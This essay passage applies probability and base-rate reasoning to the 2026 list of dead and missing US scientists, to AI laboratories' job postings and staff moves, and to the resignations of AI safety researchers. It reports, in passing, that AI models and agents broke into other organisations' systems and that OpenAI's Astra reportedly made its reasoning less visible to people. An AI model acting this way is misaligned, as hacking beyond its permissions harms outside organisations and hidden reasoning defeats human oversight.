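Some officials were confident before the inquiry began. The committee's chairman, James Comer, told Fox News that a coincidence was "very unlikely" (Chen, Stambaugh and Boyette, *At least 10 people tied to sensitive US research have died*, 2026). He later told NewsNation that it could be a coincidence. President Trump promised an answer within a week and a half. The agencies had until 27 April to brief the committee, which complained that the Pentagon's response left "many unanswered questions" (IBTimes UK, *Missing Scientists Mystery Hits Deadline Day*, 2026).

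The clearest finding came at the end of April, when the FBI concluded in its final report on Loureiro's murder that Claudio Manuel Neves Valente had killed him over a decades-old grudge, days after attacking Brown University. Julia Cowley, a retired FBI profiler, said it was safe to take the case off the list, according to Boston 25 News' *How investigators will examine the case of missing and dead US scientists* (2026). NASA said that nothing related to the agency indicated a national security threat. According to IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link*, the FBI had no evidence connecting the cases, but its conclusions could change.

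Searchers found remains in a national forest in New Mexico, and the authorities identified them as Casias's at the end of May. As of early October, the FBI does not appear to have announced a link between any of the cases or a conclusion about the list as a whole.

### How many deaths should anyone expect?

Skeptic, a magazine that investigates extraordinary claims, puts the number of suicides in the United States at nearly 50,000 a year, which is about 15 for every 100,000 people. Homicides add roughly 5 more. Among 100,000 people over three years, that makes:

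100,000 × 20/100,000 × 3 = 60 suicides and homicides

The answer depends mostly on which group one counts. CBS News reported that the facilities involved together employ more than 20,000 people, many in support jobs without access to secrets. A broader group is the about 70,000 Americans who do nuclear work. The science writer Mick West used the more than 700,000 people with top-secret clearance in the aerospace and nuclear sectors.

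| Group | Size | Suicides and homicides expected in three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of the facilities involved | 20,000 | 12 |
| People in nuclear work | 70,000 | 42 |
| People with top-secret clearance in aerospace and nuclear work | 700,000 | 420 |

West's own estimate for the last group was about 250, so he presumably used lower rates or a shorter period. Lower rates are plausible, since people who have passed a security check and hold a steady job may well be at less risk than the average American. But halving the rates would still give 21 for the middle group. These figures also exclude heart attacks, cancer and car accidents, which kill far more people, and deaths from all three have appeared on some version of the list.

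Chance alone would produce ten or more suicides and homicides about three times in four in the smallest group, and almost every time in the larger ones. Ten such cases are therefore nearly as probable without a plot as with one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The committee's ten actually include only two homicides and no death that the authorities had ruled a suicide. Both homicide victims worked at universities, outside the 20,000.

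Disappearances are harder to estimate. In *Math and statistics help explain the FBI's ‘missing scientists’ cases*, the statistician David Hand roughly estimated for Flam that if about 200,000 American adults go missing each year, some 50 of them should be among the 70,000 people in nuclear work. But most missing people turn up again, and four people on the committee's list were still missing in the autumn. If I guess that one missing person in fifty stays missing for months, Hand's figure falls to about one a year. Among West's 700,000 people, it would be about ten a year.

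So four lasting disappearances in ten months would be unusual among nuclear workers alone but not in the wider group. The wider group is the fairer comparison because the list includes a NASA materials specialist and a long-retired general.

This arithmetic can't rule out a murder. If chance produces about 60 suicides and homicides in three years, the total will commonly vary by eight or so either way, and a campaign that killed five people would not stand out from that variation. Investigators would have to examine the individual cases to find it.

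The disappearances of Chavez, Casias, Garcia and McCasland in New Mexico between May 2025 and February 2026 deserve the closest look. Chris Swecker, a former assistant director of the FBI, told WHMI that he found the disappearances inherently suspicious, though he thought the deaths were unconnected and was not convinced there was a conspiracy. He argued that a hostile intelligence service would certainly want to know about the missing people's work, which is true for some of them. Garcia reportedly had top security clearance at an organisation that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, and support staff can know useful things. But Garcia and McCasland each seem to have left home with a gun, and people close to them feared that they might harm themselves or did not want to be found, which fits a personal crisis better than an abduction.

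### How the list grew

People usually compiled the lists by working backwards. After McCasland disappeared at the end of February, interest in him led people to search for earlier cases like his. The New York Post reported a ninth death or disappearance on 9 April, and the Daily Mail reported a tenth on 11 April. By 22 April the former congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene counted 11, and Tuquero found 14 names in circulation by 28 April.

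The list-makers could keep adding names because they had never settled who belonged. A list supposedly about nuclear secrets included a pharmaceutical researcher and two people who had studied anti-gravity. *There Is a 14th Missing or Murdered American Scientist*, by alisav, adds a woman whom earlier reports had described as a musician who went hiking while possibly suicidal. The writer had discovered that she was also a neuroscientist with ties to two weapons laboratories. Almost anyone with a scientific career in New Mexico could have such ties.

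The period also grew longer. One post on X placed ten cases within the past twelve months, another placed them within two years, and the committee counted from 2023. The 14 cases that Tuquero examined go back to 2021.

Even so, eight of the committee's ten cases fell between May 2025 and February 2026. This clustering could be the start of a campaign, but a backward search would also produce it, because recent cases are easier to find and relatives are still appealing for information. Telling these explanations apart would require an equally thorough search for cases from an earlier period, such as 2019.

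Skeptic's main objection is that the lists leave out everyone else. A fair test would compare the share of people in sensitive work who died or vanished with the share in other work. If the two shares are the same, there is nothing to explain. The lists include only some of the people in sensitive work who died or vanished. Flam notes that nobody has statistics on how many scientists and people in related jobs get shot, vanish or die of undisclosed causes in a given period, so nobody can yet run the test properly.

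The physicist Michio Kaku told Fox News that such a cluster had never happened before. Hand's work on probability suggests that this is weak evidence of a signal, because combinations of events that have never happened before occur every day.

### The British deaths of the 1980s

Britain had a similar scare in 1986 and 1987, when six scientists died in about a year. Three had worked for Marconi, part of the defence group GEC. Some of the deaths were so strange that newspapers suspected murder and opposition members of parliament called for an investigation, but most were officially suicides or accidents, and nobody found a link between the deaths.

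The list later grew to 25 deaths between 1982 and 1990, or roughly three a year, half the rate that had started the scare. Most of the victims had not worked closely together, and most of their projects were unclassified, but people who believed in a plot said that they had worked on the same few secret projects, including the Sting Ray torpedo and the American missile defence programme known as Star Wars. The American story of 2026 relied on the same two claims, that the victims knew secrets and that they knew one another.

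### What a real campaign looks like

Jennifer Coffindaffer, a retired FBI agent, said investigators would expect an organised campaign to show similar victims, similar jobs or a repeated method, according to IBTimes UK. Grey Dynamics' *Dead and Missing U.S. Scientists* also finds that the mix of unrelated fields and clearance levels is inconsistent with coordinated targeting. The killings of Iranian scientists fit Coffindaffer's description, because the attackers used bombs and guns against people from one nuclear programme.

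The lack of a claim of responsibility proves little, because a government that kills in secret has good reason to say nothing. It may also make a murder look like an accident or a suicide, but its choice of victims is harder to disguise. Anyone trying to damage a weapons programme has to attack people who matter to it, and the American list includes an administrative assistant and a retired construction foreman but no known weapons designer. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat on the committee who supported an investigation, told CNN that the United States has thousands of nuclear scientists, so a foreign adversary could hardly do much harm by attacking ten people.

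A much smaller cluster could be a strong signal in a small enough group, such as the 50 or so American weapon designers of the Cold War. At the rate used above, we would expect 0.03 suicides and homicides combined in a group of that size over three years. The chance of two or more would be about 1 in 2,300, so two such deaths would justify an urgent inquiry.

That holds only if someone had decided to watch the designers before anyone died. A workforce of 100,000 contains 2,000 groups of 50, and about one of those groups would have two such deaths in three years by chance. Someone who searched the groups afterwards would probably find it, and could then describe its members as the country's leading experts in their specialty, whatever it was.

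## What do AI companies' hiring and job advertisements reveal about their plans?

Nobody has good figures on how many scientists vanish in an ordinary year, but there is plenty of data on how companies hire. Economists have compared millions of job advertisements and online CVs with companies' later sales, profits and share prices, and found that hiring gives some information about how companies will perform, but not much about any single company. Hiring by frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, has been a fair guide to their plans but a poor one to how well those plans would go.

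### Vacancies and share prices

American companies have to report their year-end headcount, but little else about their hiring. Their careers pages are much more up to date. *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?* (Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues, 2019) tested whether investors could learn anything from these pages.

*Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company's Performance* (Maxey, 2020) describes a study of 2,255 public companies from August 2007 to the end of 2016. The researchers used data from LinkUp, a search engine that collects listings from employers' own websites. They compared each company's number of vacancies with the previous day's, which gave them more than 2.8 million daily observations.

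Companies that added vacancies tended to grow faster over the next year in staff, overheads, sales and earnings, according to a study quoted in LinkUp's *The Market Reaction to Job Listing Data*. Share prices also tended to rise in the two trading days around an increase in vacancies and to fall around a decrease. This held when the researchers excluded days with earnings announcements and controlled for company news. Both patterns were stronger when a company was probably hiring extra staff than when it was replacing people who had left.

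LinkUp sells this data, so it has a reason to publicise the result. Alex Nekrasov, one of the researchers, told Maxey that hiring can also be a bad sign, for instance when a chief executive has become overconfident. Outsiders can't easily tell this from a careers page, because confident and overconfident companies advertise for the same people.

*Identifying overvalued stocks with corporate job postings* finds that the rate at which companies advertise jobs helps to distinguish overvalued shares from those that deserve a high price, even during the Covid-19 crisis. Most of the effect came from comparing companies within the same industry. This suggests that it is more useful to compare an AI company's vacancies with those of other AI companies than with those of companies in other industries.

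### What departing staff know

Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020), in *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns*, looked at people who had actually moved. They collected the LinkedIn CVs of about a million people who had worked for large American companies between 1985 and 2016. For each company and month they calculated:

net outflow = (people leaving − people joining) ÷ staff at the start of the month

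They then tested a strategy of buying shares each month in the quarter of companies with the lowest net outflow and betting against the quarter with the highest. After allowing for five standard factors that explain share returns, the strategy earned 0.42 per cent a month, or about 5 per cent a year. Among companies that had listed on the stock market in the previous three years, it earned about 1.1 per cent a month.

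Departures predicted returns better than arrivals did. Moves by engineers, scientists and middle managers were especially informative, probably because these people see costs rising before investors do. LinkedIn users from the sample whom the researchers surveyed generally said that an employer's prospects had mattered more to their decisions than personal reasons such as family. However, only about 400 of the 2,500 people contacted replied, and they may have remembered their decisions as shrewder than they were.

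The data were also thin for individual companies. In an average month, the sample included about four people leaving a company and five joining it. The effect was stronger where the sample covered more of a company's staff, so the gaps in the data probably weakened the measured effect rather than creating it. Agrawal and colleagues published the study in the Review of Financial Studies in 2021.

Even so, an outsider judging a single company would gain very little. If a share's monthly return typically varies by 9 percentage points around its average, a low-outflow company with an average advantage of 0.42 points would do better than a high-outflow company in about 51 months out of 100. The strategy works because it averages over hundreds of companies.

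AI specialists may be a special case, because they are scarce and carry knowledge that changes quickly. Li, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to trace AI specialists' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They scored each company with PageRank, a method first used for web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies.

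A company whose score was one standard deviation higher was worth about 2.3 per cent more the following year, after adjusting for its assets, cash and the size of its AI and other workforces. This may be partly because investors and specialists notice the same promising companies. In the same study, about 73 per cent of the most central American companies in AI hiring kept their place from one year to the next, compared with about 91 per cent in other hiring.

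The study is limited evidence about today's laboratories because its data stop in 2022 and include only moves between companies headquartered in the same region. They omit, for example, researchers who leave an American company for a Chinese one.

### Jobs that nobody fills

Vacancies are a weaker signal if companies don't mean to fill them. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, estimated that up to 21 per cent of job advertisements may be for such "ghost jobs". The estimate is based on about 269,000 interview reviews that applicants posted on the website Glassdoor. Ng used a large language model to label some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, trained a smaller model on those labels, and used it to classify the rest.

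This method is indirect, because the applicants didn't know whether the vacancy was real. One of the suspicious reviews describes both three months without a call and an interview with hardly any questions, but a disorganised personnel department could also explain this. On the other hand, the reviews leave out applicants who never got an interview, some of whom must have applied for jobs that didn't exist. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower.

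Other figures are similarly rough. Younger (2026), in *Ghost jobs are real. But the story being told about them isn't*, cites estimates between 18 and 27 per cent and warns against treating all unfilled vacancies alike. SHRM, an American association for personnel managers, cites a finding by the data company Revelio Labs that employers now make half as many hires per advertisement as in 2019.

Ng found ghost jobs more often in specialised industries and larger companies, which suggests that AI laboratories may post a disproportionate number of them. But Ng's definition includes advertisements that a company keeps open to find rare specialists for later, and these still show which skills the company wants.

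A group of advertisements is also safer evidence than a single one. If 21 per cent are ghosts, a lone advertisement has about a one in five chance of being one, but three for the same project would all be ghosts only about once in a hundred times. (This assumes that they are independent. A company that posts one speculative advertisement for a project may well post several.)

### What the AI laboratories advertise

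In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied vacancies in early March 2026 at four leading American laboratories: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. The most revealing advertisements were for work on products the companies did not yet sell.

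| Company | Project | Open roles | What the advertisements suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Its own chips | 21 | An internal chip development effort |
| OpenAI | Consumer device | 15 | Portable, battery-powered, with a camera, running AI models on the device itself |
| OpenAI | Robotics | 7 | Training robots in simulation, some perhaps with soft coverings |
| OpenAI | Social products | 2 | An early-stage project |
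| OpenAI | Jobs platform | 1 | Training people, certifying their skills and matching them with employers |
| DeepMind | Robotics | 9 | A humanoid robot with dexterous hands |
| DeepMind | Smart glasses | 2 | Control by voice |

OpenAI's vacancy for an engineer to build imaging systems for a battery-powered device is strong evidence that it was working on such a device, because a company that only makes software has little use for that skill. Recruiting people who can machine plutonium would be strong evidence of a bomb programme for the same reason. The single vacancy for a jobs platform is much weaker evidence. None of the advertisements shows that a product will go on sale, because companies must hire engineers long before they know whether the work will succeed.

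The advertisements also showed where the companies expected to make money. Over the previous year, sales and related work had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Many of the new jobs involved helping customers get started with AI, which suggests customers were finding it difficult. Each company had ten vacancies for selling to American government bodies.

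Research made up only 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles and 7 per cent of OpenAI's, but this does not mean that they were losing interest in research. Advertisements show which posts are vacant, not how many people already work in each team. A company that doubled its vacancies while the share for research fell from 10 to 7 per cent would still be looking for 40 per cent more researchers than before. Laboratories can also directly approach the researchers they most want.

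Drawing conclusions from a missing advertisement is even riskier. xAI had 27 open roles for people who supply or label data, while the other three companies had none dedicated to labelling. According to Denain and Hutcheson, those three also depend on human labellers but tend to use outside firms or hire less visibly. DeepMind advertised almost no sales jobs because Google's sales staff already sell its models. Rudolf Peierls could learn from the German lecture lists because they had to include every professor who was teaching, but companies don't have to advertise their jobs.

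### Can anyone score the predictions?

Most analyses of AI companies' vacancies describe what the companies are doing now, which makes their claims hard to check. Lindsay's Newsletter's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* instead made predictions, including that OpenAI would reveal a consumer device and that major publications on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, would appear. These are fairly weak tests. The device prediction also relies on recent leaks, so a launch would not show that the vacancies alone were enough to predict it. A laboratory that already does interpretability research would probably publish more of it anyway.

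The newsletter also noted that OpenAI had 25 vacancies for "forward deployed engineers", who install AI systems at customers' offices, while Anthropic had two. Denain and Hutcheson grouped all the technical jobs that help customers to adopt AI, and found that they made up 17 per cent of open roles at OpenAI and 11 per cent at Anthropic. The gap between the companies therefore looks large or modest depending on which job titles one counts.

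Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's vacancies. This should allow better tests, since anyone can look up what a company was advertising on a given day, how long each vacancy stayed open and what happened afterwards.

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) provides a partial test for China by comparing two start-ups' job advertisements with their revenue.

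| Company | What it advertised for | Where its revenue came from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | Mostly marketing, with vacancies in at least ten places outside mainland China | About 70 per cent from consumer products in 2024 and 2025; 73 per cent from international markets in 2025 |
| Z.ai | Mostly selling to businesses, with some roles aimed at state bodies and others at the American market | 73.7 per cent from running models on customers' own systems in 2025; 9.8 per cent from international markets |

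The advertisements match the accounts well. Because the accounts covered earlier years, the match shows that vacancies can reflect a company's existing business, but not that they can predict how it will change. Z.ai's advertisements for people to expand its American business are probably better evidence of its hopes for that business than of how much business it already had there.

Job advertisements can reveal what equipment a company uses. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, advertised for an engineer to speed up its models using CUDA, the software for programming Nvidia's chips. A company that had stopped using Nvidia's chips would have no reason to ask for that skill. Another ByteDance advertisement gave priority to people who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon, so the company was also exploring alternatives. Neither advertisement shows how many chips of each kind ByteDance has, which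 matters more to officials trying to limit China's computing power.

Companies also use advertisements to impress applicants. In one, Z.ai claimed to have trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. This may well be true, but Wu and colleagues think that Z.ai's largest models are probably 10 to 100 times as large, and that Chinese laboratories rarely use Chinese chips for the first and longest stage of training a large model.

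Even simple averages depend on the method. American laboratories asked applicants for an average of 5.5 years' experience and Chinese laboratories for 1.6, if advertisements that gave no figure are counted as asking for none. When Wu and colleagues used only advertisements that gave a figure, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years.

### An advertisement for a chemical weapons expert

Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, at a salary of $245,000 to $285,000, and that OpenAI was also looking for chemical weapons experts. If a government quietly recruited such people, an intelligence analyst would have good reason to suspect a weapons programme.

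Anthropic's job advertisement mentioning chemical weapons and explosives is more likely a sign of safety work than of plans to develop weapons. The person hired would work on how AI systems handle information about these weapons and explosives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios (*Help wanted*, 2026) that the company regularly hires people who understand such harms to test its models and strengthen its defences before release. The job titles name the exact harm to attract the right candidates.

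A company has an obvious motive to say this, but there are other reasons to believe it. Anthropic advertised the post openly, which a company staffing a secret weapons project would be unlikely to do. Other companies have run into the same problem. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, said the company's newest model had raised concerns in early training, "particularly around bio risk", according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*.

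Iran's Physics Research Centre also claimed a defensive purpose. Its recruits' skills could not show whether that was true, because defending against a weapon takes much the same knowledge as building one. The centre's purchases made its claim harder to accept, and nobody has reported comparable purchases by Anthropic.

The advertisement suggests that Anthropic thinks its models can help somebody make such weapons, or soon will be able to. But Axios notes that critics accuse the company of being too gloomy, so the hiring is better evidence of Anthropic's fears than of its models' abilities.

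### Meta's hiring drive

In June 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Wang, as its first chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2026). Several of his senior engineers joined Meta with him.

This was close to what the industry calls an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff, sometimes without buying the company. Mint describes getting Wang as the more critical part of the deal. Outsiders can notice an acqui-hire more easily than ordinary recruitment, because the price becomes public and a whole group moves at once. But the price exaggerates what the buyer paid for the people, since Meta, for example, also received almost half of a company.

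Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then offered researchers at rival laboratories pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. Meta hired more than 50 specialists from leading AI organisations, according to the Croatian tportal article *Meta predstavila svoj dosad 'najmoćniji AI model'*. Meta soon froze hiring and split the new group into smaller teams.

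Anyone watching could have correctly concluded that Meta was unhappy with its existing models and wanted a competitive one quickly. Its dissatisfaction was hardly a secret, since developers had received its Llama 4 model coolly that April, but the size of its job offers showed how seriously Zuckerberg took the problem. Meta also invested about $72 billion in 2025, and observers expected it to invest up to $135 billion in 2026, which supported the same conclusions.

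The drive revealed much less about what Meta would release. When Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, it kept the design and code to itself, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). An outsider might reasonably have expected the new team to let anyone download a better model, as Meta was known for doing with Llama. Wang said safety concerns were part of the reason for withholding Muse Spark's design and code. Meta says it will go on publishing models it considers safe.

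Nor could anyone have worked out from the hiring how good the model would be. The results came gradually.

| Date | Model or report | How it compared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | In Meta's own tests, slightly ahead of rivals in health questions and web research; mixed results elsewhere |
| June 2026 | Reports from inside Meta | Staff whom Meta had asked to try it for programming still preferred Anthropic's Claude |
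| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Behind the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on one programming leaderboard |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta said that it had caught up with both companies |

The April figures come from *Life After Llama*, which gives Muse Spark 42.8 per cent on a set of difficult health questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 40.1 per cent. The June report comes from the Financial Times, as retold by Mint, and the July comparison from Fortune (2026). Wheatley (2026) reported Meta's own September claim in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Meta's statements about its test results deserve some caution, because critics had accused it of training Llama 4 on benchmark answers, which a former Meta executive denied.

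A prediction in mid-2025 that the hiring would give Meta a leading model within a year would therefore have been wrong, or at best partly right. But dismissing the hiring drive as a waste of money looked less sensible by September 2026 than it had in April. Programming may also be the wrong test, because Meta designed Muse Spark mainly for its own apps and smart glasses.

The recruits' contribution is also hard to measure. Some insiders told the Financial Times that Muse Spark relied on code and data from Llama 4, although Wang had described it as built from scratch. If the insiders are right, the people Meta already employed deserve part of the credit. Historians have the same difficulty separating the work of the German rocket specialists from that of the Soviet engineers around them.

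### Two departures in one week

In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known AI researchers within a week. Noam Shazeer, who co-led development of its Gemini models, was leaving for OpenAI, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026). John Jumper, known for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was going to Anthropic.

Zero G Talent, a recruitment company's blog, took the two exits as a sign that Google's size no longer guaranteed it could keep its most important people. It also called Jumper's choice a vote on where the next major platform would emerge. Two people's decisions are far too little evidence for either claim. The blog linked Jumper's move to Anthropic's vacancies for work on programming tools, but gave no evidence that he would be working on such tools there.

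Departures in the same week are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose ten researchers famous enough to make the news leave a large laboratory each year, at random times. The chance that at least two leave in the same week is about 60 per cent. If only five leave, it is about 18 per cent. Reporters would notice the pair but not the many weeks in which nobody left.

The two men's destinations are slightly more informative. A rival trying to hire a whole team from Google would probably have hired both, but they went to different companies. That fits either two separate decisions or a shared reason for wanting to leave Google. Knowing whether less famous colleagues were leaving at the same time would help distinguish these explanations, because the study of LinkedIn CVs found its effect in the movements of ordinary staff.

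The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind were increasingly likely to leave for Anthropic rather than the other way round, according to Fortune (2025). By June 2026, Anthropic had a model that some of Meta's engineers preferred to their own company's. The direction of the moves alone doesn't show whether the engineers recognised early that Anthropic was doing well, helped to make it do well, or joined once its success was already visible. Other researchers have left AI companies because of disagreements over safety, and a count of departures doesn't distinguish them from people who left for better pay.

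## What can an outsider infer when AI researchers resign or go silent?

Researchers who leave an AI company over safety often explain their reasons publicly, so outsiders can examine their claims as well as count the departures. The reasons fall roughly into four kinds, and outsiders can learn different things from each.

| Stated reason | Example | What an outsider might learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
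| Alarm about capability | Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 | What insiders expect of models nobody else has seen |
| Dispute over policy | Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in February 2026 | How a company makes decisions |
| A better offer | The specialists Meta hired in 2025 | Which companies are spending heavily |
| Exhaustion | Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, 2026 | How fast new models are arriving |

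Alarm attracts the most attention as a motive because the person may have seen something hidden. Exhaustion attracts the least, but it can also be somewhat informative. Four people told the Financial Times that several staff at the British institute that tests the most advanced models for the government had taken leave or sought counselling, according to 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*. They blamed intense testing before each release, and technology that was improving and spreading faster than expected.

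### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He soon joined Anthropic.

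Outsiders could partly check this complaint, because OpenAI had made its promise in public. Within days, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received its share. The resignations were therefore good evidence that OpenAI was giving the work less priority than it had promised, but they gave outsiders almost no reason to think it was about to build the systems the team was supposed to control.

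Outsiders could also easily read too much into where people went next. Jeff Wu, who had worked on the team, moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left it too. His account is in Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies. Wu said that OpenAI emphasised the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, whereas Anthropic emphasised the risks and needed to believe that its competitors were evil. In his view, both arguments led to building more powerful AI.

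### What had Sutskever seen?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid". The board gave no details, and people online began to ask what Sutskever had seen. On 22 November, Reuters reported that several researchers had warned the board about a discovery called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems.

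OpenAI probably had an important unreleased advance when its board dismissed Altman. In September 2024 it released o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, which reportedly grew out of Q*. But there is little evidence that the advance caused the dismissal. Three days after the dismissal, Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return, which would be strange if he thought Altman was mishandling a dangerous breakthrough.

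According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that finding, but Sutskever supported it in October 2025, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He described a long memo to the board accusing Altman of dishonesty. He also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so the idea can't have begun with a discovery in the autumn of 2023.

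The guess that Sutskever had seen something was also likely to be right whether or not he had fallen out with OpenAI's chief executive, because a leading laboratory almost always has unreleased results.

### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Outsiders could not check this claim because he named no decision and predicted no event, so his letter was neither confirmed nor refuted when Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' systems later that year.

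Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week with an essay in the New York Times. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, whose users had left what she called an "archive of human candor" about their health, relationships and careers. OpenAI had already announced that it would test advertisements, so readers could check the plan without relying on her. She added an insider's opinion that the company's principles might already be eroding as it tried to keep users engaged. That opinion is much harder to verify, and OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News about it.

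Two of xAI's co-founders also left that week, within 24 hours of each other. Entrepreneur covered their exits under a headline about researchers warning of peril, but reported no warning from either. Their exits may have had nothing to do with safety.

### Jacob Coxon and the models nobody had trained

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, at OpenAI from 2023 and at Anthropic from May 2026. He resigned in September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

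Outsiders could check what Coxon wrote about his colleagues' beliefs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two of them confirmed it within a couple of days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Both still worked at the company, so they had more to lose than Coxon did.

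Many machine learning researchers were already worried before any of the 2026 models existed. In a 2022 survey, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and at 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Worry among researchers is therefore weak evidence that one of them has just seen something frightening.

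Coxon's account of Anthropic's plans also held up fairly well. He had decided to leave after a conversation with the company's head of research about the following year. In October Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems would improve themselves, and says Anthropic claims it would otherwise lose to rivals. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes a warning in the prospectus that using AI for research could make the models advance faster than the company can develop safety measures. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the business plan supports Coxon's account better than the warning does.

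Outsiders could not check his main fear, because it concerned models that did not yet exist. He told New York Magazine that he might really be afraid of the models Anthropic was about to train, or of the generation after them. He had some basis for a forecast, because people who work on pretraining know what their company expects from the next model. In November he gave a date, telling AFP that highly dangerous systems could arrive by the end of 2027, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

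Later in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of development. He may have been responding to the hacking incidents as much as to Coxon. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Coxon stood with protesters outside its headquarters.

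### The autumn of 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the beginning of October after three and a half years. He had helped draft its safety framework and had overseen the safety reports for twelve major launches. According to Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he objected to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI describes this practice openly, and the summer's incidents were public, so outsiders could judge much of his argument. They could not see whether staff had enough time to do careful work between launches, which he had been well placed to observe. OpenAI replied that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

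OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October. The company said on X that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit it had brought in to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

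Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI would not be more specific and the evidence consists of private messages. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a September article about its new model Astra, which reportedly used a design that made its reasoning less visible to people. If the article prompted an investigation, it probably contained something true or close to it. Outsiders may therefore have learned more about Astra from the investigation than from the dismissals.

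Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August, slightly before Coxon, and nobody outside could have learned much from it at the time. He had joined in October 2024 and led a team that built research infrastructure. He explained his departure only three months later, in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He argues that Anthropic has an incentive to distrust its competitors, because it justifies racing by saying that nobody else can be trusted to lead. He also cites Anthropic's public decision to drop its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, which outsiders could check. He credits the company with delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers to safety work.

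An outsider sorting Anthropic's departures in September would probably have classed Zarkesh's as ordinary. It is unknown how many other people who left quietly had similar reasons.

### What distorts the signal

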